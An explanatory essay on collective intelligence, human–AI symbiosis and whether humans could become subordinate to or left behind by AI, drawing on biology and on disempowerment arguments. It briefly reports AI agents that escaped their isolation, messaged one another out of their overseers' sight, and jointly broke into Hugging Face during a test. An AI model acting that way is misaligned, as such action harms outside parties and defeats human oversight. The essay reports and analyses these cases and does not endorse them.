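# Collective intelligence and symbiosis with machines: could humans be left behind or become a subordinate part?

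## What could "left behind" and "subordinate" mean?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems as a group, whether its members are people, machines or both. A jury has some of it, and so do a research team, a stock market and an ant colony. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than any of its voters. Suppose that each of three people judges a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Their majority verdict is then correct about 65 per cent of the time, and with 101 such people the figure rises to about 98 per cent. (By the same arithmetic, voters who are wrong more often than right do worse in larger numbers.)

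AI systems are now part of such groups. People consult them, give them work and set several of them to work together. Some writers expect these people and machines to become one larger intelligence. People disagree about whether humans would be partners in it, parts of it or bystanders to it, and imprecise terms make the disagreement harder to follow. "Subordinate" and "left behind" can each describe a miserable life or a pleasant one, and "symbiosis" suggests that both sides benefit, though the term doesn't require it.

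### Symbiosis and merger

The nineteenth-century German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as any persistent living together of unrelated organisms, according to Bosch, Blaser and colleagues (2024) in *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*. Biologists sort symbioses by what each side gains in fitness, roughly its success in surviving and leaving offspring. In mutualism both sides gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains and the other loses. The same pair can fit more than one category. For example, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* raises a person's risk of ulcers and of cancer in the lower stomach, but lowers the risk of cancer of the oesophagus and of childhood asthma. *A Developing Symbiosis* therefore presents the kinds as a continuum, along which a relationship can shift when its surroundings change.

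Applied to people and AI, symbiosis means a close, lasting association of two different kinds of thing, and the word doesn't specify who benefits. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who brought it to computing in 1960, had in mind a mutually beneficial arrangement in which people set the goals, as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. Fitness is also a poor guide to what people care about. A human population could grow for centuries under an arrangement that gave nobody a say in anything, and a biologist who measured benefit by counting offspring would record a gain.

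A merger goes further than symbiosis. It couples people and AI so closely that they act as one unit, or that natural selection works on them as one. The unit they form is called a composite. Either criterion can be met without the other. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg focus on selection. In a 2025 opinion article, excerpted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), they argued that growing interdependence might turn people and AI into a single evolutionary individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a fairly demanding condition for this: the composites themselves would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. His simplest illustration is a society that ensures every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Today's language models do not meet the condition, because they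 persist and improve through retraining without any human–AI pair leaving descendants.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether such a composite would also be a single thinker as a separate question. Conversely, someone who makes every decision with a chatbot may already think with it as one system, though no evolutionary biologist would count the pair as an organism.

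A tight coupling between a human and an AI does not determine which of them is in control. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) groups human–AI pairs partly by how much the two sides exchange and how much control the human keeps. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument, and its owner makes every decision that matters. A language model that serves as a collaborator has abilities of its own, and the cooperation lasts only while its goals and the person's overlap. In the tightest couplings, both sides take part in perception and decision-making. If human control stays strong, corrections travel quickly and errors get caught. Control can also fail, as when an isolated person grows attached to a chatbot that keeps agreeing and the exchange feeds a delusion. The paper adds that this can happen even to someone who is not of low ability.

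### Three outcomes and four tests

In *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Rainey asks when AI stops being a mere tool and becomes a partner, or even part of a larger organism. Much the same question applies to people. A partner helps direct the larger intelligence. The whole still needs a subordinate part, but that part does not direct it. People who are left behind are outside the leading intelligence, which does not need them and which they cannot follow.

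Four tests help to tell these outcomes apart:

- Contribution: does the part add something?
- Comprehension: does it understand the whole?
- Control: does it steer the whole?
- Exit: can it leave?

A partner passes all four, at least to a fair degree. A subordinate part passes on contribution and fails on control, while comprehension and exit may go either way. Anyone left behind fails on contribution, comprehension and control together, and exit hardly matters because the whole would not miss them. Four familiar cases give these results:

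| Case | Contribution | Comprehension | Control | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion in a cell | Vital | None | Very little | None |
| Ant in a colony | Real, though one worker hardly counts | None | A tiny share | Possible, and harmful to the ant |
| Employee in a firm | Real while the job lasts | Partial | Small alone, larger in a group | Yes, at a price |
| Working horse after the tractor | Gone | None | None | Worthless |

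The mitochondrion, which descends from a free-living bacterium, is a clear case of a part that is indispensable but powerless. Mitochondria produce ATP, the cell's fuel, and a person quickly dies without it. Yet a mitochondrion's own DNA holds the instructions for only 13 proteins, according to *Regulation of proteostasis and innate immunity via mitochondria-nuclear communication*. *The role of the nucleus in the control of mitochondrial precursor proteins* reports that humans have about 1,500 mitochondrial proteins and that the genes for 99 per cent of them are in the cell's nucleus. A mitochondrion therefore cannot build itself or live on its own.

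A member of a collective can be free to leave and still be badly harmed by leaving. Nothing confines an ant to its colony, for example, but *Social isolation shortens lifespan through oxidative stress in ants* reports that carpenter ants kept apart from their colony become hyperactive, use space differently and die sooner. The researchers traced the damage to a build-up of reactive oxygen compounds in tissues that function like a liver, and used drugs to confirm that this pathway causes the harm.

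No part of an ant colony passes the control test either. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and the colony's choices emerge from workers responding to each other and to what is in front of them. A person could likewise become a subordinate part of a composite that no human or machine directs, although people often imagine subordination as having a master.

This is partly true of firms too. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, observe that a corporation acts with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. They also give an ancient example of a failed comprehension test, in which a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without grasping what the accounting system did for the economy, and the system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. Most employees are in the scribe's position to some degree and would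 not call it a catastrophe. Unlike the mitochondrion, they can resign, and their employer would rather they did not. Strikes work because of both facts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that unions would lose this leverage once employers could use AI instead of workers. If they are right, being able to leave gives people leverage only while their work is needed.

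Working horses show what happens when a group's work is no longer needed. Their numbers collapsed in the twentieth century because tractors pulled ploughs more cheaply, even though the horses were as good at it as before. A horse that refused to pull was a problem for a farmer in 1900, but hardly any farmer would have noticed by 1960. Many of the horses that remain are kept for sport or company, and some of them surely live better than any plough horse did, though farming no longer depends on them.

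Kulveit and colleagues call the human version of this relative disempowerment. People stay well off through shares, state payments or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and most activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to what humans want. In their harsher variant, absolute disempowerment, people in a rich economy struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them. The comparison with horses is weak in one obvious respect, since people own the AI companies and write the laws, while horses had no such control. How much this protects people depends largely on whether ownership and law would remain effective once the economy no longer needed human work.

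"People" is also ambiguous, since it may mean each person or humanity as a whole. Almost no individual today passes the control test for the world economy, but human beings together still make most of its decisions. A future in which a few people direct the machines and everyone else follows differs from one in which no human directs anything, although an ordinary person's life might look the same in both.

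### AI in late 2026

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. Developers train such a model to predict how a text continues, using a huge amount of human writing, and then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and often other agents. It can start copies of itself, give each a piece of the job and combine the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks they complete half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the figure was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos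 Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure, and stronger models have appeared since. Agents also act in groups, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

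### The pessimistic argument and the reply

Assembled from several writers, the pessimistic argument runs like this:

1. People and AI systems are combining, so that work, government and culture increasingly depend on both.
2. The machine part of this combination will become faster and abler than the human part.
3. In a combination of unequal parts, the abler part comes to direct the whole.
4. A part that does not direct the whole is either still needed, and so subordinate, or no longer needed, and so left behind.
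5. People will therefore become subordinate or drop out.

Premise 4 mostly restates the definitions. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is not obviously true, since many managers direct engineers who are more able than they are. Rainey comes close to this argument when he warns that people could end up "essential but subordinate", but he bases his warning on position rather than ability. In his view, the component best positioned to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information commands the composite. A fast, able machine might well hold that position, but this needs to be shown.

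Someone could reject premise 3 and still be pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in six claims that involve no merger and no ruler. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI removes that need, both kinds of influence weaken. AI also pursues the systems' existing harmful incentives more effectively. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

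Evans and colleagues, all three of whom work with Google, supply most of the optimistic reply. In the same form:

1. Intelligence has always been collective, and its great advances (language, writing, law, bureaucracy) came from new forms of social organisation, with no upgrade to the individual brain.
2. AI continues this series, since its models learn from the record of human communication and will work in mixed groups of people and machines.
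3. In such groups no single member directs the whole, however able it is; roles, rules and mutual checks do the directing.
4. People can design those institutions and hold places in them.
5. People will therefore remain working members of a larger intelligence and keep a share in steering it.

Evans and colleagues agree with the other side that most of the minds in the coming intelligence will be non-biological, and their example of the scribe shows that they do not expect every member to understand the whole. They defend people's ability to contribute and to exercise control jointly through institutions. For instance, they suggest that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and that each branch of government could check the others' systems, much as the American founders intended human officials to check one another.

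The weak point in Evans and colleagues' argument is premise 4. They write that humans remain in the loop, but their own model of a good institution gives no reason why humans should. They argue that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If so, an AI that filled the role of judge more cheaply and reliably could replace the human judge without damaging the court.

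## Are people already parts of a larger intelligence?

The pessimistic and optimistic arguments both start from the claim that people and their machines are combining into something that thinks as a group. Long before AI systems existed, writers claimed that people form a larger intelligence, but they disagreed about what holds it together and what becomes of the person inside it.

### The global brain tradition

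*Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces comparisons between a society and a living body back at least to Aristotle. The global brain is the more specific idea that people and their networked machines form one planetary thinking system. The novelist H. G. Wells proposed an early version that was essentially a reference work. In *World Brain* (1937), he complained that encyclopaedias had so far served only a cultivated minority. He wanted a large permanent staff to index all human knowledge, keep the index current and open it to everyone. In a lecture reproduced by Project Gutenberg Australia, he argued that plans for uniting the world depended on mankind "having a unified mind for the job". He thought people and governments were guessing about matters on which exact knowledge already existed.

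Wells's citizen remains a separate person with their own purposes, but understands the world far better than before. Heylighen regards Wikipedia, which had more than three million English articles by 2010, as close to the world memory that Wells had in mind. Wells's assumption that shared facts produce shared aims is doubtful, because wars have continued even though Wikipedia has settled many arguments about facts.

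Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, believed that evolution produces ever more connected structures and that consciousness grows with the connections. He considered the brain the most connected structure so far and expected the next to be the noosphere, a worldwide layer of thought and communication that would eventually work as one mind. He wrote that thinking other than collectively was already becoming a little more impossible every day. He denied that the noosphere would dissolve the individual. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, he argued that union differentiates, so that people become more fully themselves by joining with others.

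Teilhard gave no mechanism beyond the connections themselves, and later attempts to supply one haven't been convincing. The physicist Peter Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level of organisation appears at around ten billion units. They took this to be roughly the number of neurons in a brain, and the number of people on Earth will soon be close to it. Heylighen points out that the usual estimate for the brain is nearer 100 billion, and that the argument was only a loose analogy.

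In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock argued that human society had become a literal living creature, which he called Metaman, with people as something like its cells. In his account, specialised work, transport and telecommunications hold it together. He counted machines as part of its body because people make them, just as an animal's cells make its shell or teeth. He also argued that Metaman thinks, because science, government and business take in information, interpret it and act on it. Stock insisted that belonging to Metaman doesn't diminish anyone, since an average person in a rich country has comforts and choices that kings once lacked. But he also wrote that its long-term direction lies largely beyond individual control.

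Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed Stock's book when it came out and accepted nearly all of it except the place it gave people. His review, *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, points out that Stock first suggests that humans will be part of Metaman indefinitely, but later mentions technologies that would probably reshape or replace them. Moravec thought the second view was right. He argued that automation was already pushing people out of productive work, and that unmodified humans could hope for "a comfortable retirement" or for help in turning themselves into something more useful. His objection applies to every theory in this tradition, because a larger organism could exist and still replace its present parts, as a body replaces most of its cells.

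Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, has done the most to replace the metaphor with specific mechanisms. In the 1990s he and his student Johan Bollen designed methods by which the web could learn from its users. If many people go from one page to a second and then to a third, the system strengthens those links and eventually adds a direct link from the first page to the third, much as repeated use strengthens a connection between neurons. He also relies on stigmergy, in which one person's work leaves a trace that prompts someone else's. For example, one person writes three sentences about a village on Wikipedia, another adds a description of its church, and a third corrects a date, without anyone assigning the work.

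Nobody controls such a network, and Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, argues that belonging to it would make its members freer. His argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A system facing many kinds of disturbance needs many kinds of response, so a society whose members all think alike would cope badly. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently when some ants stray from the trail. Shared rules limit some freedoms but give people more freedom overall, as the highway code does for drivers. Hermits and communes could stay outside if they did no harm, though Heylighen expects few people to want to, because the benefits of belonging are large and will keep growing.

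By the exit test, this is less reassuring than Heylighen intends. If the benefits of staying rise every year, so does the loss from leaving, and the right to leave gives people little bargaining power if almost none of them can bear that loss. A cooperative group also has to deal with free riders, who take the benefits without doing the work. Heylighen's remedy is conformist pressure, in which the majority imposes its ideas on the minority, but this is in tension with his argument for freedom, which needs people who think differently. The two are compatible if people conform only about rules, but majorities have usually demanded conformity on other matters too.

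Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, predicts that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts rather than sit in a single AI system. In the summary of a later talk, Heylighen expects this intelligence to reach a practical version of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence, with many dangers on the way. Benevolence has the least support of the four, because strengthening the links that people use most makes a network better at giving them what they click on, which may or may not be good for them.

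### Do groups have a general ability?

Psychologists can study collective intelligence through controlled experiments on small groups. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues asked in *Science* whether groups show the same pattern. They ran two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, and then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks.

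Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18 per cent. Woolley's team called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. It predicted how well a group played draughts, which the average intelligence of the members did not significantly predict. Groups with a higher *c* tended to have more equal turn-taking in conversation (a correlation of 0.41), members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and a larger share of women (0.23). The researchers attributed the last correlation mostly to women's higher scores on the eyes test.

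The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a modest tendency for scores to rise together is enough to produce it. If a study uses k tasks and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, about the average that Woolley's team found, this comes to 42 per cent. Five unrelated tasks would still give 20 per cent, and rather more in a sample of only 40 groups, because chance correlations inflate the largest factor. Intelligence tests for individuals give similar percentages, but they rest on a century of data.

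Critics disputed both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data in 2017 and concluded that the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also showed that a few groups making hardly any effort could create the appearance of a general ability. In 2016, Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis tested groups that worked through computers and found no single factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find one in three studies with 312 people, but the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and turn-taking and the share of women made no difference.

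The largest analysis so far, by Christoph Riedl and colleagues in 2021, pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. It supported a general factor and found that the way a group worked together predicted its score better than the members' skill did. Woolley and Thomas Malone, both from the original team, took part, so the analysis isn't an independent check, but its size makes it hard to dismiss the factor as a fluke of 40 small groups. The cause of the factor is less certain than its existence, and matters more for people's future place. If a group's ability comes mainly from how its members listen and share work, people who are good at this could remain valuable among more capable machines. If it comes mainly from the members' own ability, replacing the weaker members, who might be the humans, would improve the group.

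Even a solid *c* would show only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that a group does more than its members could do separately. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) proposes a different measure: the information processing in the whole system minus the sum of what each member does alone. Anything above zero counts as non-trivial collective intelligence. The measure applies to people, ants and even neurons, which are not aware of their own workings or the purpose they serve.

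### The scribe and the grain

People are aware of much more than neurons are, but they can still be far from understanding the whole system they work in. The Sumerian scribe in the essay by Evans and colleagues is an example. He might have worked in a temple storehouse some four thousand years ago, pressing a record into wet clay each time barley came in from the fields or went out as rations to weavers and canal diggers. Other scribes would have combined his tablets with theirs, and from the totals officials could tell in winter whether the store would last until the harvest and how many canal workers it could feed. No one could have remembered all this. Scribes of the late third millennium BC carried a foreman's shortfall over from one year's account to the next, so the accounts preserved information for longer than any scribe could remember it.

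The scribe passes the contribution test, since without records the officials would be guessing, although another trained man could replace him tomorrow. His result on comprehension is mixed, because he understands his own tablet well, and far better than the illiterate diggers whose rations it lists, but not how thousands of tablets together affect the supply of food and labour. He has little control. He can miscount, by accident or for a bribe, but he doesn't set the ration. He would probably lose a great deal by leaving, because he too is paid in barley and his skill is worth little outside an institution that keeps accounts.

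The scribe is therefore a subordinate part by the four tests. It is fair to call the system more intelligent than him if intelligence means solving problems, because the accounts made it possible to spread a harvest over a year, which he could not have done alone. It is also reasonable to guess that he did not grasp the system's function, though he left no record of his views on it. Some of his superiors may have understood much of it.

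Clay cannot add, however, so people had to work out every total in the storehouse and make every decision that followed from it. The scribe did not understand the whole system, but all the understanding that went into it was human. A king who disliked the results could question the people responsible, in a language they shared and at the speed they worked.

### When most of the members are AI agents

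The theory of the global brain does not require this human majority. Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligence that emerges from "all human and technological agents" interacting over the Internet, and sets no minimum for the human share. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe society as a superorganism shaped mostly by the interactions among its agents and much less by whether those agents are augmented humans, self-driving cars or whole cities. They see this as liberating. In a world of abundance, they argue, nobody would have to cooperate to survive, and joining in would be a choice. But if the kind of agent hardly matters, the superorganism does not particularly need humans. Heylighen's argument from variety does not show that humans are needed either, since a network that needs many points of view could get them from different AI systems.

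The first large public experiment with such a network came at the start of 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote and gave away OpenClaw, software that runs an AI agent on a person's own computer. It connects a language model to the owner's files and messaging apps, keeps notes between days, and starts the agent at intervals so that it can act without a new request. In late January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where agents were supposed to write all the posts while humans watched. Within days the site's reported membership passed a million. Agents appeared to debate whether they were conscious and to start a religion about lobsters, which drew press coverage.

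The security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent, so readers couldn't be sure which of the famous posts came from a machine acting on its own. The economist David Holtz analysed the first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents were active. The network's overall structure resembled that of a human one, with a few very busy members and only a few steps between any two of them, but the exchanges hardly resembled conversation. More than nine in ten comments got no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates.

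Moltbook was therefore poor evidence for a society of machines, at least in its first days. It would probably have scored close to zero on the measure that Harré and colleagues propose, because agents that don't answer one another add little to what each would write alone. Evans and colleagues call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic" glimpses of what is coming, and the data support little more than that. People also kept a strong position there, since they had set the agents up, could read every word and could switch the software off.

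The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were far fewer than those on Moltbook, but they coordinated far more. They were working on a shared problem and could use one another's findings, whereas the Moltbook agents mainly had an audience. Connecting a million agents apparently does little by itself, as Teilhard's critics would have expected, but a thousand agents with a common task may do a great deal. The owners of the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned the details only after an investigation.

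### Coordination without a mind

A sceptic can grant all of this and still deny that anything larger is thinking. Thousands of farmers who don't know each other use prices to decide how much wheat to sow, yet nobody thinks the wheat market has beliefs. On this view, a network can coordinate people very well even if every thought in it belongs to an individual person or machine. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of society as an organism, made a similar point against his own comparison. As Heylighen recounts, Spencer observed that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in one small part of its body, whereas a society has no organ of feeling and its consciousness is spread through all its members. Spencer concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members, rather than the reverse.

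Heylighen answers that whether society is strictly a superorganism matters less than whether treating it as one helps to explain and predict events. He compares society to a sponge, whose cells can also survive separately. This is a reasonable standard, but his own forecasts only partly meet it. In 2007 he expected the coming decades to bring an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values and standards. Warehouses and security software have moved some way towards the first two, but there is no sign of a consensus about values.

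The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a better reply in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that some organised groups hold views that are not simply their members' views added up. They build on a puzzle in which three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law says he does only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
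|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A court that wants to give coherent reasons can vote on each condition and apply the law to the results, but it will then award damages even though two of its three judges think none are due. That verdict belongs to the court as a whole, so a lawyer trying to predict its next decision has to study its past rulings and procedures as well as its judges' opinions.

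This reply rebuts the claim that only individuals can hold a view, but it gives much less support to the idea of a global brain. Courts and firms have procedures that keep their decisions consistent over time, but humanity as a whole does not. It makes treaties and breaks them, and no body has both the job of noticing the contradiction and the power to remove it. The evidence therefore supports a plural version of the first premise, that people already belong to many overlapping and competing collective intelligences, a few of which act as agents in their own right. AI systems are joining these collectives as individual firms and ministries adopt them.

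Even if the sceptic is right that the larger system has no mind, it can still leave people without a say. The price of wheat can ruin a farmer though no one intended it, and the scribe's family went hungry if the storehouse accounts came up short, whether or not the accounts amounted to thought. People in that position need a way to change the system's rules, and whether they have one depends on which parts of the system can change them.

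## In a human–AI organism, which part would govern?

Independent living things have joined into a single organism several times in the history of life, and in one famous case one partner ended up with almost all the control. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg take that case as a warning about people and AI. Their argument is about what natural selection does to the parts of a new organism, so it applies only if people and AI could form an organism in the biological sense, which takes more than working closely together.

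### How separate organisms become one

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit and from then on reproduce only through it. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares the outcome to Russian dolls. A hive contains bees, a bee contains cells, a cell contains mitochondria, and natural selection can act at each level. The levels can conflict. A cancer cell that keeps dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, but may kill the body it lives in.

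A transition is fraternal if the units that join are of the same kind, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian if they are of different kinds, like the two microbes. A merger of people and AI would be egalitarian, though the name is misleading, since an egalitarian transition can end in great inequality. Cells of the same kind have to reproduce as a group, while partners of different kinds, which can each reproduce already, have to do so together so that the offspring of a good partnership inherit both halves of it.

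Natural selection can work on wholes only if they differ from one another (variation), their offspring resemble them (heredity), and their differences affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction). Beehives meet all three conditions, because hives differ, send out swarms that found new hives, and pass on the queen's genes. Crowds on railway platforms meet only the first, because the crowds themselves don't reproduce, even though many of the people in them do.

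Breeders use the formula R = h²S, which shows how the conditions depend on each other. S is the gap between the average of the breeding animals and that of the whole herd. The heritability h², a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that reaches the next generation, and R is the resulting change. If the breeding animals are 10 kilograms heavier than average and h² is 0.3, their offspring will be about 3 kilograms heavier than average. S is zero without variation and h² is zero without heredity, so selection changes nothing if either is missing. For a human–AI composite, each term has to describe the human and the AI together.

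### Reeds, wells and inherited phones

The start of such a transition is hard to explain. Biologists normally explain a complicated ability such as reproduction by natural selection, but selection cannot act on groups until groups have offspring. Rainey and his colleagues have proposed a solution they call ecological scaffolding, in which the environment supplies the missing conditions at first.

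His example is a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat then drift over and colonise the bare reed. The new mat descends from the mat its founders left and resembles it, so mats have something like parents and offspring merely because the reeds stand apart. Over many rounds, cells that multiply fast but build a flimsy mat lose to slower ones that put more into the glue that holds the mat together.

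Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the egalitarian version with two strains of bacteria standing in for the partners. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. They grew mixtures in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 mixtures furthest from yellow and took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the rest to start 60 new ones. After 35 rounds the mixtures still contained both strains. When they chose the survivors at random instead, the green strain, which grows faster, took over every well.

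The experiment showed that selection on wholes can override selection on their parts, though the researchers had to supply the walls, the deadline and the copying. Rainey expects the partners to eventually do these jobs themselves. Suppose that only one in ten offspring communities resembles its parent, until a mutation that makes the red cells respond to the green ones raises that to one in two. If only the communities that resembled their parents survived each cull, the mutant line would leave five times as many survivors per round as its rivals, and 125 times as many after three rounds. In mathematical models of such communities, the resemblance persists even after the outside rules stop, but the experiment did not run long enough to show this in living bacteria.

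For people and AI, law and custom could take the place of the wells, as in Rainey's example of a society in which children inherit AI systems from their parents. A rule requiring parents to pass on copies of their devices' contents would be enough, without any change to human genes. Families already do part of this when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, since versions from two parents could compete and harm the child. He also worries that a state or a religious group could alter what passes down to steer each generation towards its own goals.

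People also depend on hammers, and hammer designs also pass from one generation to the next, so a sceptic might say the same of them. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but points out that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas an AI system learns from a person and prompts new behaviour at once. Dependence on both sides could therefore grow much faster.

He rejects the idea that people could form such an organism without machines. Human societies do not produce offspring societies as hives produce new hives. One society may displace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. To make human groups reproduce, a government would permanently have to assign everyone to a group, forbid people to marry or move outside it, and split the groups that did well. AI matters to his argument because people can copy it from parent to child, but cannot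 copy a society that way.

In 2023 Rainey called such transitions between people and AI "imminently realizable". His 2025 article with Hochberg is more cautious about timing and wider in scope. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the two biologists see early signs in AI systems' influence on people's choice of partner, career and education, and in people's growing reliance on them for memory and decisions. People might eventually supply the combined organism's energy and reproduction while AI acted as its information hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". On Bownds's reading of the article, competition between cultures could turn into competition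 between combinations of culture and AI. If these combinations are the unit they have in mind, the difficulty Rainey raised in 2023 returns, because cultures do not reproduce as hives do either.

The researchers who describe this scenario call it speculative, and Rainey repeats the word in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. That 2026 article examines what would have to be true if humans and AI merged in this way, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology notes that it does not predict such a merger.

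### Three routes to a composite

A transition is "autogenic" when a line of organisms produces something new and later comes to reproduce together with it. A merger with AI would be autogenic because people made AI, whereas the complex cell formed from two microbes that had evolved separately. Most things that organisms produce, including dams, tools and language, change how their makers evolve without becoming part of a new individual. Some break away completely, such as certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that began as cells of one animal and now spread between animals as independently evolving lines. Others may become part of a new individual. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group came to serve as the seeds from which new groups grew. Rainey thinks people could easily overlook an autogenic transition because the new component would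 look like a mere tool most of the time.

He describes three ways it might happen with AI. In the first, AI systems last for a long time and influence human affairs but never reproduce, as is true of today's language models. Such a system could still alter human evolution, for instance by affecting who meets whom and who has children.

However, it would not create a composite that evolves. If two families rely on the same central AI, and one has five children and the other has one, all six children grow up with the same system, so neither family passes on a partnership that differs from the other's. The people may evolve and the developer may improve the AI, but the heritability (h²) of the combination is zero. The AI is like the reeds in the pond, which shaped how the mats evolved without being part of them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* mentions a borderline case in which institutions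 let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend on the coupling, which comes closer to selection on the combination, though the combination would still have no offspring.

On the second route, AI systems have their own descendants. An AI agent might copy itself to new machines with small changes, and the versions people found useful would spread while the others disappeared. Researchers have experimented with simple programs of this kind for decades. If people came to depend on such lines of AI, and each side did better with the other, selection could begin to act on the partnerships. The two sides could also have conflicting interests, as partners in nature often do, and would need a way to deal with cheats.

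The third route is inheritance from parents, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate. The AI need not reproduce by itself, because the rule for handing it down links each human–AI partnership to a parent partnership and an offspring partnership. An inherited AI system that taught a child to read and kept the family's records would be part of how that child developed. A beaver's dam may also outlast the beaver, but it remains part of the surroundings and does not help form the next beaver.

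Unlike the first route, the second and third can both lead to human–AI partnerships that differ from one another, produce new partnerships and pass on their differences. An independent AI line may become attached to human families, or families may start handing down an AI they made.

### What happened to the mitochondrion

If such a composite did evolve, Rainey expects its parts to lose independence, as parts have in every known transition. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and only a body's eggs or sperm produce the next generation. The parts can also end up unequal, as they did when an archaeon, a type of single-celled microbe, and a bacterium formed the complex cell. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and kept only a small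 part of its DNA.

Rainey draws two conclusions from this. Control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, and that part need not be the biological one. And having started the merger protects nobody, because selection on the whole depends on what each part now does for it, wherever the part came from. People could invent AI, bring it into their families and workplaces, and still end up in the mitochondrion's position. (Hochberg adds that such a change need not be threatening.)

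The second conclusion follows from the theory, but the cell is not really an example of it. Biologists do not know whether the archaeon swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon, so it isn't clear that either started the merger and then lost control of it. The cell does show that two partners can both remain indispensable while one regulates the other. The chloroplast, which captures sunlight in plants, is a second example. It also descends from a free-living bacterium and lost most of its genes, many of them to the nucleus.

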